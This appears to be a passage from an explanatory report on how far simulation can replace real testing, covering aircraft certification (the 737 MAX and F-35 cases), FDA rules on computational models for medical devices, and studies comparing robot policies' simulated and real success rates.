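The evidence behind simulators is weaker for stalls than for normal flight. Test crews rarely take large airliners deep into a stall, so developers have to supplement flight recordings with wind-tunnel data and the judgement of pilots who know how such aircraft behave. A simulator built on this evidence may be good enough for teaching pilots to recognise a stall and lower the nose, but its results would be much less convincing as proof that a new aircraft can recover from one.

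### Replacing test flights with calculation

Manufacturers would like to use simulation to certify the aircraft itself with fewer test flights, a practice called certification by analysis. US rules for large airliners already allow some of this. For performance and handling, a manufacturer may replace tests with calculations that are based on test results and equally accurate. For structures, it may use analysis alone if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. An emergency evacuation normally requires a live demonstration, but the FAA can accept a combination of analysis and testing that gives equivalent data.

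These provisions work best for filling gaps between measurements. A manufacturer that has measured take-off distances at light and heavy weights can calculate the distance for a weight in between with some confidence. For a wing of a new shape, there are no measurements of similar wings to work from, so the manufacturer has to show that its method works before using it to avoid tests.

Even the first case is difficult for machine-learning functions. Two camera images of a runway may look almost the same to a person and still lead a neural network to different answers, so tests on either side of a condition are weaker evidence of how the network will behave in that condition. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works alongside people, and released more detailed proposals for comment in November 2025. It asks the applicant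 to define the conditions in which the function will operate and show that the data represent them. Simulated images could fill gaps in the data, but the applicant would have to show that these images are representative, which again requires real measurements.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is at an earlier stage. It separates functions that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Neither regulator's document sets a fixed amount of real testing that simulation can replace, so applicants have to settle the amount case by case.

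### The alerts missing from the 737 MAX tests

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a simulator test can mislead even if it reproduces the aircraft's motion correctly. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

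Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were. It depended on pilots recognising the problem quickly and responding correctly, which Boeing assessed in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, the testers moved the stabiliser directly, at the same speed and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the controls become heavier.

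The testers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the activation. In a real aircraft, that reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the cause of the activation affected how hard the problem was to recognise. Boeing told investigators that the test was about pilots' response to the activation, whatever its cause.

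On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading of this kind activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the final few inputs. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They then used manual trim and landed safely.

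Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced another false reading. The flight data suggest they switched the electric trim off, but the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The electric trim appears to have been back on about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

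The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the agency was concerned about the gap between those assumptions and what crews experienced when several alarms went off at once. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models, so the weakness extended beyond one simulator session. A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

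A fuller test might not have prevented the accidents. Pilots in a simulator often expect something to go wrong and may react faster than a crew on a routine flight. The NTSB was also working from preliminary information. But the test Boeing ran could not have revealed the effect of the alerts, however many pilots took part. After deciding in 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, Boeing put pilots in a motion simulator again and left the hazard classification unchanged.

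The simulation tested whether pilots could counter this movement of the stabiliser, but the safety assessment relied on it to show that they would recognise and counter MCAS when a sensor failed. To test that, the testers needed to start with the failed sensor and reproduce all its effects in the cockpit. A more realistic model of the aircraft's flight would not have fixed the problem. The warehouse operator could make the same mistake by testing how staff react when the robot stops unexpectedly, but leaving out the flashing lights and blocked aisle that would come with a real fault.

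### The F-35 trials that nobody could fly

Flight tests cannot answer some questions. The F-35 fighter, for example, has to survive against modern air defences and aircraft in numbers that no US test range can reproduce. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) therefore required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment. There, pilots fly against simulated opponents from cockpits connected to a model that runs F-35 software. In its fiscal 2020 report, the office described the simulator as the only adequate place for these trials apart from real combat against such forces.

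The simulator was due by the end of 2017 but was not ready until 2023. DOT&E would not approve the trials until the simulator was accredited, meaning formally judged fit for this use. The office also warned in the 2020 report that without flight data to validate it, the simulator could give misleading results to the people deciding on production. The data had to come from instrumented aircraft on open-air ranges. So even a simulator built for situations that nobody can fly depends on flight tests, which can check its model of the aircraft's sensors and performance in simpler situations.

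Engineers still have to extrapolate from that check. If the simulated F-35 detects two real radars at the right distances, they have good reason to trust that part of the model, but less reason to trust its predictions for a dozen radars working together. The models of enemy weapons also depend on what intelligence agencies know about those weapons.

The programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2023), the simulator had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began, including some in its models of the F-35, the battlefield and the opposing forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. The trials were finished by 21 September. There were 11 against attacking aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground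 targets and air defences.

The decision rested on live tests as well as the simulator. In testimony to Congress, the test office's director, Schmidt (2024), counted 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events alongside the 64 simulated trials. AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, described the analysis as combining simulated and open-air results. The 64 simulated trials were meant to show how well the aircraft fights in demanding conditions, and they would be far too few to establish that a failure is rare. Even if the aircraft had succeeded in every one, and the trials had been independent and alike, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of nearly 5%.

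DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. The Pentagon had delayed that decision for years because the required tests needed an accredited simulator, but it let the fleet grow in the meantime. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that more than 900 F-35s already existed when the trials ended. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (2024), the approval came after nearly thirteen years and fifteen batches of production. Because the report is classified, outsiders cannot judge how closely the simulator agreed with the flight data.

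The accreditation did not cover later versions of the aircraft. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, describes a new simulator model to match a later software release. An initial version was due in late 2025, but the programme did not expect to complete the validation and accreditation needed for operational trials until early fiscal 2027. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports against the new aircraft software during the year, many of them about functions that had worked in previous versions, so earlier results cannot simply carry over.

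### What aviation requires before simulation replaces flight

Where flight is possible, aviation regulators accept a simulator in its place only after a comparison with measurements from the real aircraft has shown that the simulator is accurate for the task. The regulator must be able to inspect the comparison and can refuse to accept the simulator for conditions that the data do not cover. If the aircraft or the simulator changes, the regulator may reconsider whether to accept the simulator.

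By this standard, the warehouse operator could measure the robot's stops with empty and full bins, then use a simulator for the loads in between. A wet floor would need its own measurements. To learn how staff respond to a sensor failure, the operator would have to simulate the failure along with its alarms and side effects, and test with real people.

When the F-35 programme relied on simulation beyond the conditions it could fly, it did so only for trials that the test ranges could not provide, and it tested much else in the open air. The operator would struggle to claim the same exception for a person stepping into the robot's path, because it can stage that encounter on its own floor with a dummy.

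## When do medical device regulators accept simulated evidence?

The FDA mostly accepts simulation alongside tests on real materials and real people, because patients vary much more than aircraft of the same type. Those aircraft fly almost identically, so one set of flight recordings can validate a simulator for all of them, but a simulated patient who matches one real person may be a poor guide to another. In the best-known case where simulation replaced a whole stage of testing, the next stage was a closely monitored trial in people.

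### The stages for a high-risk device

A stent for the thigh is a metal mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery. Engineers first squeeze, bend and corrode a new stent on the bench. They also test it for fatigue, because every pulse of blood flexes the metal slightly. A heart beating 72 times a minute beats about 380 million times in ten years. A machine that pulses the stent 50 times a second can reproduce that in about three months.

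A bench machine has no living tissue, so researchers next implant the stent in animals such as pigs or sheep. Weeks or months later they examine the arteries for clots, inflammation and scarring. These animals usually have young, healthy arteries, whereas the patients will have old and hardened ones.

The first study in people is small, often with about a dozen patients. In the US, the manufacturer needs an investigational device exemption, which is permission to use an unapproved device in a study. If 15 patients have no serious complications, the true complication rate could still be nearly 20%, by the rule of three. The study can reveal gross problems before more people receive the device, but it cannot show that complications are rare.

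A pivotal trial, typically with several hundred patients, then compares the stent with an existing treatment or a preset target. It provides the main clinical evidence for premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Few such trials last ten years, so evidence about late fractures still has to come from bench tests and calculation. After approval, the FDA can require further studies, and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions.

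### Similarity in place of a human trial

Many devices reach US patients without going through all these stages. Under section 510(k) of the device law, a manufacturer can show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This route does not require prospective testing in people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*), though the FDA can ask for human data. The FDA calls a device "cleared" if it takes this route and "approved" if it completes premarket approval.

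The case for 510(k) is that the older device has a record of real use. If surgeons have implanted a spinal rod for years, a new rod of the same alloy and nearly the same shape will probably behave like it. Simulation suits this comparison because the manufacturer only has to show that the new rod is no weaker than the old one, and simulation errors that affect both rods equally cancel out.

The case is weaker when small differences build up over several generations of devices. It is also weaker for software that learns from data, because two programs with the same purpose can make different mistakes if their developers trained them on different scans.

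### Judging a simulation by its risk

*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, by FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024), lists four uses of simulation in submissions. A manufacturer can simulate its device to produce evidence, build a simulation of the patient into the device's software, test the device on a "virtual cohort" of simulated patients, or use a modelling tool that serves many devices.

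In November 2023 the FDA issued guidance on how to justify trust in computational models used in medical device submissions. It builds on V&V 40, a standard the engineering society ASME published in 2018. The standard is written for engineers who validate a model against controlled bench tests. The guidance adds other comparisons, including with data from animals, individual patients and whole populations.

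The FDA illustrates the procedure with fatigue fracture in a metal implant, an example that suits the stent. The manufacturer first states the **question of interest**, which is whether the stent will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads (squeezing from all sides) it is likely to meet. It then states the context of use, which is how the model will help answer that question. If the stent comes in 40 sizes, for example, a computer model could calculate the strain in each (how far the metal stretches relative to its length), and engineers would run the fatigue test on the three sizes with the highest strain.

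The next step is to assess **model risk**, the possibility that the simulation will contribute to a wrong decision that harms someone. It has two parts:

- *Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. For the stent it is moderate. Real stents go through the fatigue test, but the model chooses which ones, and a bad choice could leave the weakest size untested. Without the fatigue tests, the influence would be high.
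- *Decision consequence* is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer, taking account of both its severity and its probability. A broken stent can block the artery, so the consequence is high.

Making the model more accurate doesn't change either part of the model risk, but it helps the manufacturer reach the credibility required at that level of risk. The manufacturer can lower the risk by relying more on other evidence. The warehouse operator's tests with a dummy work in the same way, because they reduce the harm that an error in the robot simulator could cause.

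The manufacturer then plans its evidence and sets credibility goals. The plan should cover both verification and validation, and each aspect of this work has a scale of rigour. In the FDA's example, the scale for the number of real stents in the validation tests runs from one sample to several to a statistically relevant number. The higher the model risk, the higher the level of rigour should be.

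Before running the tests, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence should be enough, and the FDA recommends that the manufacturer ask for its comments at this point. Setting the goals early makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result, though a manufacturer that misses a goal may still argue that the evidence is adequate.

### Does the validation apply to the stent?

V&V 40 also requires engineers to assess whether the validation is relevant to the context of use. A good match between simulation and test results can mislead them in two ways.

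One problem is that the tests may have measured a different quantity from the one that matters. Strain inside a strut thinner than a millimetre is hard to measure, so engineers often measure the force needed to squeeze the whole stent instead. A model could predict this force correctly and still underestimate the strain at one sharp corner, where a crack would start.

The other is a difference in conditions. The bench rig may squeeze the stent evenly inside a smooth tube, but hardened deposits in a real artery can press on one side. An artery in the thigh also bends and twists as the patient walks. The question of interest covered only radial loads, so fractures from bending would need a separate study even if that question were answered convincingly.

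After the tests, the manufacturer judges whether the results support the planned use. The closer the predicted strain is to the level at which the device could fail, the more accurate the model needs to be. Suppose the metal in a stent can survive repeated strains of 0.40%, the model predicts at most 0.25%, and validation suggests that the real strain could be 15% higher than predicted. The real strain could then reach 0.29%, which is well below the limit. If the model had predicted 0.38%, the same error would take the strain to 0.44%, and the stent could break. The manufacturer then explains this reasoning and the model's limitations in a report separate from the simulation results.

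Neither the standard nor the guidance gives a formula for deciding when a model is credible enough. An FDA scientist at the agency's 2024 webinar called the decision a matter of justification and "somewhat subjective". This flexibility is reasonable given the variety of devices, but it means manufacturers cannot tell from the guidance alone what level of evidence they need.

An FDA reviewer at the same webinar said that simulation alone could in theory support approval of a device in the highest risk class, but that this would be hard in practice because both parts of the model risk would be close to their maximum. He thought combining simulated patients with real clinical data would be easier. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* reports that many existing models have not been rigorously evaluated, and that good human data for validating them are scarce.

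### Virtual patients in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through an algorithm that adjusts the dose. Developers traditionally tested these algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

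In January 2008 the FDA accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal tests. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022), written by one of the simulator's developers, shows that it replaced the animal stage but not the clinical trials. The simulator contained 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose weights, insulin needs and other characteristics varied roughly as they do in real patients. According to *Diabetes Technology*, it could simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds. The University of Virginia said that replacing the animal trials cut development time from several years to six months.

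Human trials began soon afterwards. In the first multinational study, 20 adults in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier stayed in research units for two sessions of about 22 hours. The algorithm controlled their insulin in one session, and they had conventional pump treatment in the other. Staff could watch their glucose and step in if it fell too low.

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that, in later trials, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in patients under closed-loop control than in the simulator's virtual patients. Underestimating hypoglycaemia is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an algorithm that gave too much insulin could look safe. Developers revised the simulator in 2013. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system in type 1* explains that they changed how it models insulin's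 action at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

The 2008 and 2013 versions had another fault, which took longer to fix. The same meal had the same effect at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real patients' response to insulin varies with the time of day, and a 2017 version added this variation. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) cited the original simulator's realistic glucose changes after meals. That was relevant evidence, but it was weaker support for predictions about a whole day and night.

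The FDA's decision was still reasonable, because it allowed only a supervised trial. In the later guidance's terms, the simulator's influence was high, but a mistake would have had limited consequences because staff were on hand. Using the same simulated results to send patients home with the device would have been far riskier. The simulator also replaced animals, which are themselves an imperfect model of a patient, so it didn't have to be as good as a human trial. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that researchers did no more animal experiments to design these algorithms after 2008.

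### A simulated breast-imaging trial beside a real one

Comparing a complete simulated trial with a human one is a harder test. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) did this for two kinds of breast imaging in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. Digital mammography takes a flat X-ray, while tomosynthesis combines X-rays from many angles into slices in which overlapping tissue is less likely to hide a tumour. Siemens had already run a human trial to support approval of its tomosynthesis system as a replacement for mammography.

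The FDA researchers called their simulated version VICTRE. They generated breasts with random arrangements of fat, glands and blood vessels, compressed them with a physics model and inserted lesions in about two-thirds of the virtual patients. They then traced simulated X-rays through the tissue into a model of the Siemens machine. Thirty image-analysis programs, trained on different samples, read the images in place of radiologists.

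Both trials measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen case with cancer than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | VICTRE | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,986 virtual | 326 women |
| Readers | 30 programs | 31 radiologists |
| AUC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
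| Gain from tomosynthesis (standard error) | 0.059 (0.006) | 0.043 (0.017) |
| Gain for masses | 0.090 (0.008) | 0.065 (0.017) |
| Gain for calcifications | 0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

(Badano and colleagues describe a cohort of 326 women but elsewhere give the size of the human trial as 400.)

The simulation favoured the same system as the human trial and matched the overall gain to within the sampling error. Its absolute scores were too high by 0.08 to 0.10, so it was better at comparing the machines than at predicting how well either would perform. The researchers had adjusted the simulated lesions until mammography scored about as well as in published studies. They avoided analysing the tomosynthesis scores while doing so, so the gain was not simply a result of the tuning. However, the human trial had finished in 2016, before they ran VICTRE, so the simulation was not predicting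 an unknown result.

The trials disagree about calcifications, tiny mineral specks that can be a sign of cancer. VICTRE found that tomosynthesis detected them better, while the human trial estimated that it detected them worse. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because the relative benefit of tomosynthesis was greater for masses than for calcifications in both trials, but this describes only the order of the effects, not their direction. The human estimate for calcifications is only about 1.5 standard errors below zero, which is too uncertain on its own to show that tomosynthesis was worse. However, the two trials' estimates differ by 0.074, more than twice the standard error of their difference. This could still be chance, since the human trial had only 29 calcified lesions and there were several subgroups to compare.

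It could also be a fault in the simulation. The virtual patients never moved, so small calcifications may have looked sharper than in real images, as Badano and colleagues acknowledge. Tomosynthesis takes longer than an ordinary mammogram, so leaving out movement probably favoured it. The standard error of 0.004 does not account for errors of this kind.

VICTRE also made the reading task easier. The programs checked a given location for a lesion, whereas radiologists had to search the whole image. Every simulated mass had the same shape and a 5 mm diameter, but nearly four-fifths of the lesions in the human trial were at least 10 mm across.

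Badano and colleagues estimate that VICTRE used about a third of the resources of the human trial and took 1.75 years instead of four. They conclude that simulated evidence would have led to a similar regulatory decision for these machines, and the overall result supports this. They also say that simulated trials should complement human trials and reduce their size. The calcification results are a good reason to keep human trials, because a regulator with only the simulated data would have had no sign that the benefit for calcifications might not appear in patients.

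### What governs AI-enabled devices?

The 2023 guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models but not standalone machine learning. If a model combines the two, the FDA recommends assessing the physics-based part under the guidance and asking the agency early about the rest. A manufacturer that tests a learned insulin controller in the diabetes simulator can therefore use the guidance to justify the simulator but needs other evidence about the controller.

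In 2026, AI-enabled devices in the US are subject to the same device law as other devices. Most go through 510(k), and new kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use De Novo. The FDA also makes recommendations specific to AI. At the end of 2024 it finalised a set on planned software changes, which TechTarget describes as non-binding. Under these, the manufacturer specifies in advance what it may change and how it will test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In January 2025 the FDA also published a broader draft on the evidence that submissions for AI-enabled devices should contain.

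The FDA has proposed extending the logic of model risk to machine learning, in a draft framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to a summary by DiMe Society, a digital-medicine organisation, the framework starts with the question of interest, context of use and model risk, as the device guidance does. An international guideline on models in drug development, which the FDA published in June 2026, uses similar terms. Neither document applies to devices, but both suggest that regulators see these steps as useful beyond physics-based models.

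### Recalls and missing clinical validation

Recalls of devices already in use show why testing before release matters. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared against the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Counting each recall of each device separately, there were 182 recall events, and 43% of them occurred within a year of clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182.

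The researchers used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into three groups: those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing patient data, and those tested in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with validated devices. If a validated device had a 4% chance of recall, one without reported validation would have about a 10% chance. The estimate adjusts for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded.

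The association doesn't prove that missing validation caused the recalls. A company in a hurry might skip clinical tests and also write worse software, and requiring the tests would then fix only part of the problem. Widely used devices may also have more recalls because more people notice their faults. "No reported validation" can also mean that the public summary left out a study the manufacturer did. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a dangerous device may never be recalled and a careful manufacturer may recall a product over a minor fault.

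Even so, the finding is a good reason for regulators to look harder at devices with no reported validation, whether or not they know the cause. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The study cannot show how many recalls either measure would prevent.

Testing on stored patient data means running the software on real scans or records from past patients, so it provides no evidence about simulation. VICTRE, by contrast, generated the patients and their images. Stored data avoid the errors of a simulated body, but they cannot show whether a doctor will trust the software's warning or how treatment will change as a result. They are even more limited for an artificial pancreas, because a patient's recorded glucose reflects the insulin the patient actually received and cannot show what would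 have happened if the algorithm had chosen a different dose. To find that out, the developer must test the algorithm in a simulator or on a patient.

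## Do robots' simulated scores predict their real ones?

Simulated scores are fairly good at predicting which of several robot policies will do best in reality, but much worse at predicting how often each will succeed. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran the same policies in both settings. Their simulators mostly ranked the policies correctly, but in one study a policy that stacked dishes without a failure in 25 real trials succeeded only 34% of the time in simulation. Most of the tests involved robot arms doing short tasks at a table, which is very different from a legged robot carrying bins among staff.

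### Where the errors come from

**Contact and friction.** A grasp either holds or slips, so a small error in friction can turn a success into a failure. Some simulators avoid the problem by fixing a soft object to the gripper once the fingers close, so it can never slip. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic and uses friction alone to hold the object.

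**Soft objects.** A rigid block has one position and one orientation, but every part of a rope can move separately. Zhang and colleagues represent a plush sloth as about 3,000 points joined by springs. They film a person handling the toy, then adjust the springs until the simulated toy moves as the real one did.

Most current policies choose their movements from camera images, so wrong colours in a simulation can change what a robot does even if the physics is right. Zhang and colleagues scanned their workspace with an iPhone, whose colours differ from those of the robot's cameras. They used five pairs of matching images to find a formula that converts one set of colours into the other.

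**Motor delay.** A real arm lags behind its commands. At half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second leaves the hand 5 cm from where the policy expects it, far enough to miss a marker pen. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts how strongly the simulated motors correct their position until the simulated arm follows paths recorded from the real one. This may not capture a delay that changes with the load.

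### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers usually summarise agreement between simulated and real scores with two numbers. The **Pearson correlation**, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If policy *i* has real score *x*<sub>i</sub> and simulated score *y*<sub>i</sub>, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

*r* = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(*y*<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² × Σ(*y*<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)²)

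A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they show no linear relationship.

**Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, the researcher finds the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest difference between its real score and any of theirs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. It is 0 if the simulator's order is right, and swapping two policies with nearly equal real scores adds little to it.

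Here are invented success rates for four policies in two simulators:

| Policy | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 45% | 65% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| D | 75% | 95% | 60% |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.075 |

Simulator 1 is perfect by both measures, but every score is 20 points too high. If a developer clears any policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time, D would pass with 95% in simulation but fail with 75% in reality. Simulator 2 looks worse because it ranks C and D in the wrong order, which would lead a developer to pick the wrong policy. But its errors average zero, and it correctly puts all four policies below 90%.

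So neither measure supports a pass mark. The correlation can also be 1 if each simulated score is half the real one, or if simulated scores rise twice as fast as real ones.

### Rebuilding real scenes

In 2020, Kadian and colleagues compared navigation policies in simulated and real rooms, and found that tuning the simulator's settings could make a poor predictor of real performance much better. SIMPLER (2024) made a similar comparison for robot arms. Jangir and colleagues report that its developers rebuilt four scenes by hand from a widely used set of robot recordings, and that its simulated scores correlated strongly with real ones. SIMPLER combined simulated objects with a real background image. Zhang and colleagues consider this insufficient for policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, because the view changes whenever the arm moves.

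Their own simulator uses Gaussian splatting, which turns a video of a scene into a cloud of coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. They tested four types of policy, all trained only on real data, on three tasks: packing the sloth into a small box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. For each type, they tested several checkpoints, or versions saved at different points in training. Each checkpoint had 20 real trials at packing, 27 at threading or 16 at pushing. To match the simulated starting positions, an operator moved the real objects until they lined up with a simulated image laid over the live camera view.

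The researchers then removed parts of the simulator's tuning to see how much the correlation fell:

| Simulator | Packing the toy | Threading the rope | Pushing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Physics less well tuned | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Colours not corrected | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

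The physics mattered most for the toy. For the block, wrong friction made almost no difference, while wrong colours nearly halved the correlation. Isaac Lab could represent the rope only as a chain of rigid links, and the researchers could not get it to simulate a stable grasp of the toy. So a developer can't assume that a simulator that works for one task will work for the next, even with the same robot and table.

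The team also used the simulator to replay the commands that the robot had executed in 897 real runs. This tests the physics alone, because the simulated camera images no longer affect the robot's movements. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 85% of runs. For clearance, however, the share of real failures that became successes in simulation matters more. It was 22% at packing, 27% at threading and only 1% at pushing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false successes at packing to simplified contact or friction. At pushing, it was more common for real successes to fail in simulation, perhaps because of small mismatches in friction and starting position.

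### Seven tasks with seven different errors

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) builds a simulated scene automatically from one video, though a person then spent a few minutes adjusting it for the robot experiments. The study compared five policies on four easier tasks, and three of them on three harder tasks after further training on 50 real demonstrations per task. Each policy had 25 real trials at each task it attempted, making 725 trials across all policies.

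The average correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV only 0.018. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, shows how far the simulated success rates were from the real ones.

| Task | Policies | Correlation | Average error (simulated − real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 3 | 0.883 | −47 points |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 3 | 0.915 | −39 points |
| Put a cup in a lidded bin | 3 | 0.910 | −21 points |
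| Put a cup in a bowl | 5 | 0.907 | −15 points |
| Put a marker in a cup | 5 | 0.995 | −2 points |
| Put fruit on a plate | 5 | 0.960 | +5 points |
| Clear the table | 5 | 0.810 | +8 points |

The correlations are similar, but the errors differ by as much as 55 points. A correction measured on one task can therefore make predictions worse on another. The policy GR00T N1.7 cleared the table in 28% of simulated runs. A developer who added the 39-point correction from the drawer task would predict a real success rate of 67%, but the actual rate was 8%.

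Ranawaka and colleagues explain that small errors in a rebuilt scene can put a policy in situations it didn't learn from, especially in long tasks and after further training on real data. This fits the large negative errors on the three harder tasks. But a developer can't count on the error always going in this safer direction.

For long tasks, the researchers also started simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. This raised the average correlation on the three harder tasks from 0.902 to 0.951, but it meant comparing part of the task in simulation with the whole task in reality. One policy scored 76% on the shortened simulated drawer task and 60% on the full real one. The higher correlation may help in choosing a policy, but the 76% is no longer an estimate of the success rate on the full task.

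Ranawaka and colleagues also tried the same policies in PolaRiS, another simulator that uses rebuilt scenes. On the task of putting a cup in a bowl, the policy with the lowest real success rate, 68%, came first in PolaRiS with 76%. They chose to skip the brief training on PolaRiS images that its developers recommend before testing, but the result still shows that one simulator's correlation with real results does not transfer to another.

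### When one policy has trained in the simulator

These comparisons used policies trained on real data. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained policies on simulated demonstrations, and the order could then reverse. Two versions of π<sub>0.5</sub>, a general-purpose robot model, attempted the drawer task:

| Further training | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations | 60% | 20% |
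| Real demonstrations | 20% | 60% |

A developer relying on the simulator would have chosen the version that succeeded a third as often in reality. The same reversal occurred with the lidded bin. In a test with a two-armed robot, a policy trained only on an exact copy of the scene put the cup in the bin in 97% of simulated trials and in none of the real ones. Adding nine variations of the objects to the training raised the real rate to 28% but left the simulated rate at 97%. A correlation measured on policies trained with real data is therefore a poor guide when the comparison includes policies trained in simulation. Some of those policies may have learned to exploit errors in the simulator.

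### Learned video models as test environments

With a learned video model, often called a world model, nobody has to build 3D models of the objects or measure their friction, but the model does need recordings of what happens when a robot touches them.

For each task, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* used about 600 short recorded episodes of a robot handling objects, which took one person around six hours to collect. It then compared the simulated and real scores of checkpoints from four types of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting configurations per task. On three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the video model than in reality. The paper argues that the model can still identify the better of two policies if the difference is large. That is reasonable for choosing between policies, but it does not extend to setting a pass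 mark. The starting configurations also came from the range that the model had trained on, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar layouts.

*RoboWorld* covers a wider range of scenes. It started from the opening images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark for which people in different places run policies on their own robots. It generated 4,186 simulated runs with eight policies and used GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, to score each run. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real leaderboard. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

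A video model must respond correctly to the robot's actions as well as produce believable images. *RoboWorld* reports a small preliminary experiment in which training a model on its own generated images kept the video plausible but made it follow the robot's actions less faithfully. The paper's solution is to mix slightly imperfect generated images with real recordings during training. Sustained contact remains difficult, because objects may change or disappear in the video while the robot handles them.

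The scoring allows for such faults. GPT-4o gives up to five points for progress and is told to credit what the policy achieved before the video went wrong. This partial credit improved the ranking, raising the rank correlation to 0.970 from 0.922 with a simple pass or fail. But it can't show what the robot would have done after the fault. If an object vanishes halfway through a run, for example, nobody learns whether the robot would have dropped it.

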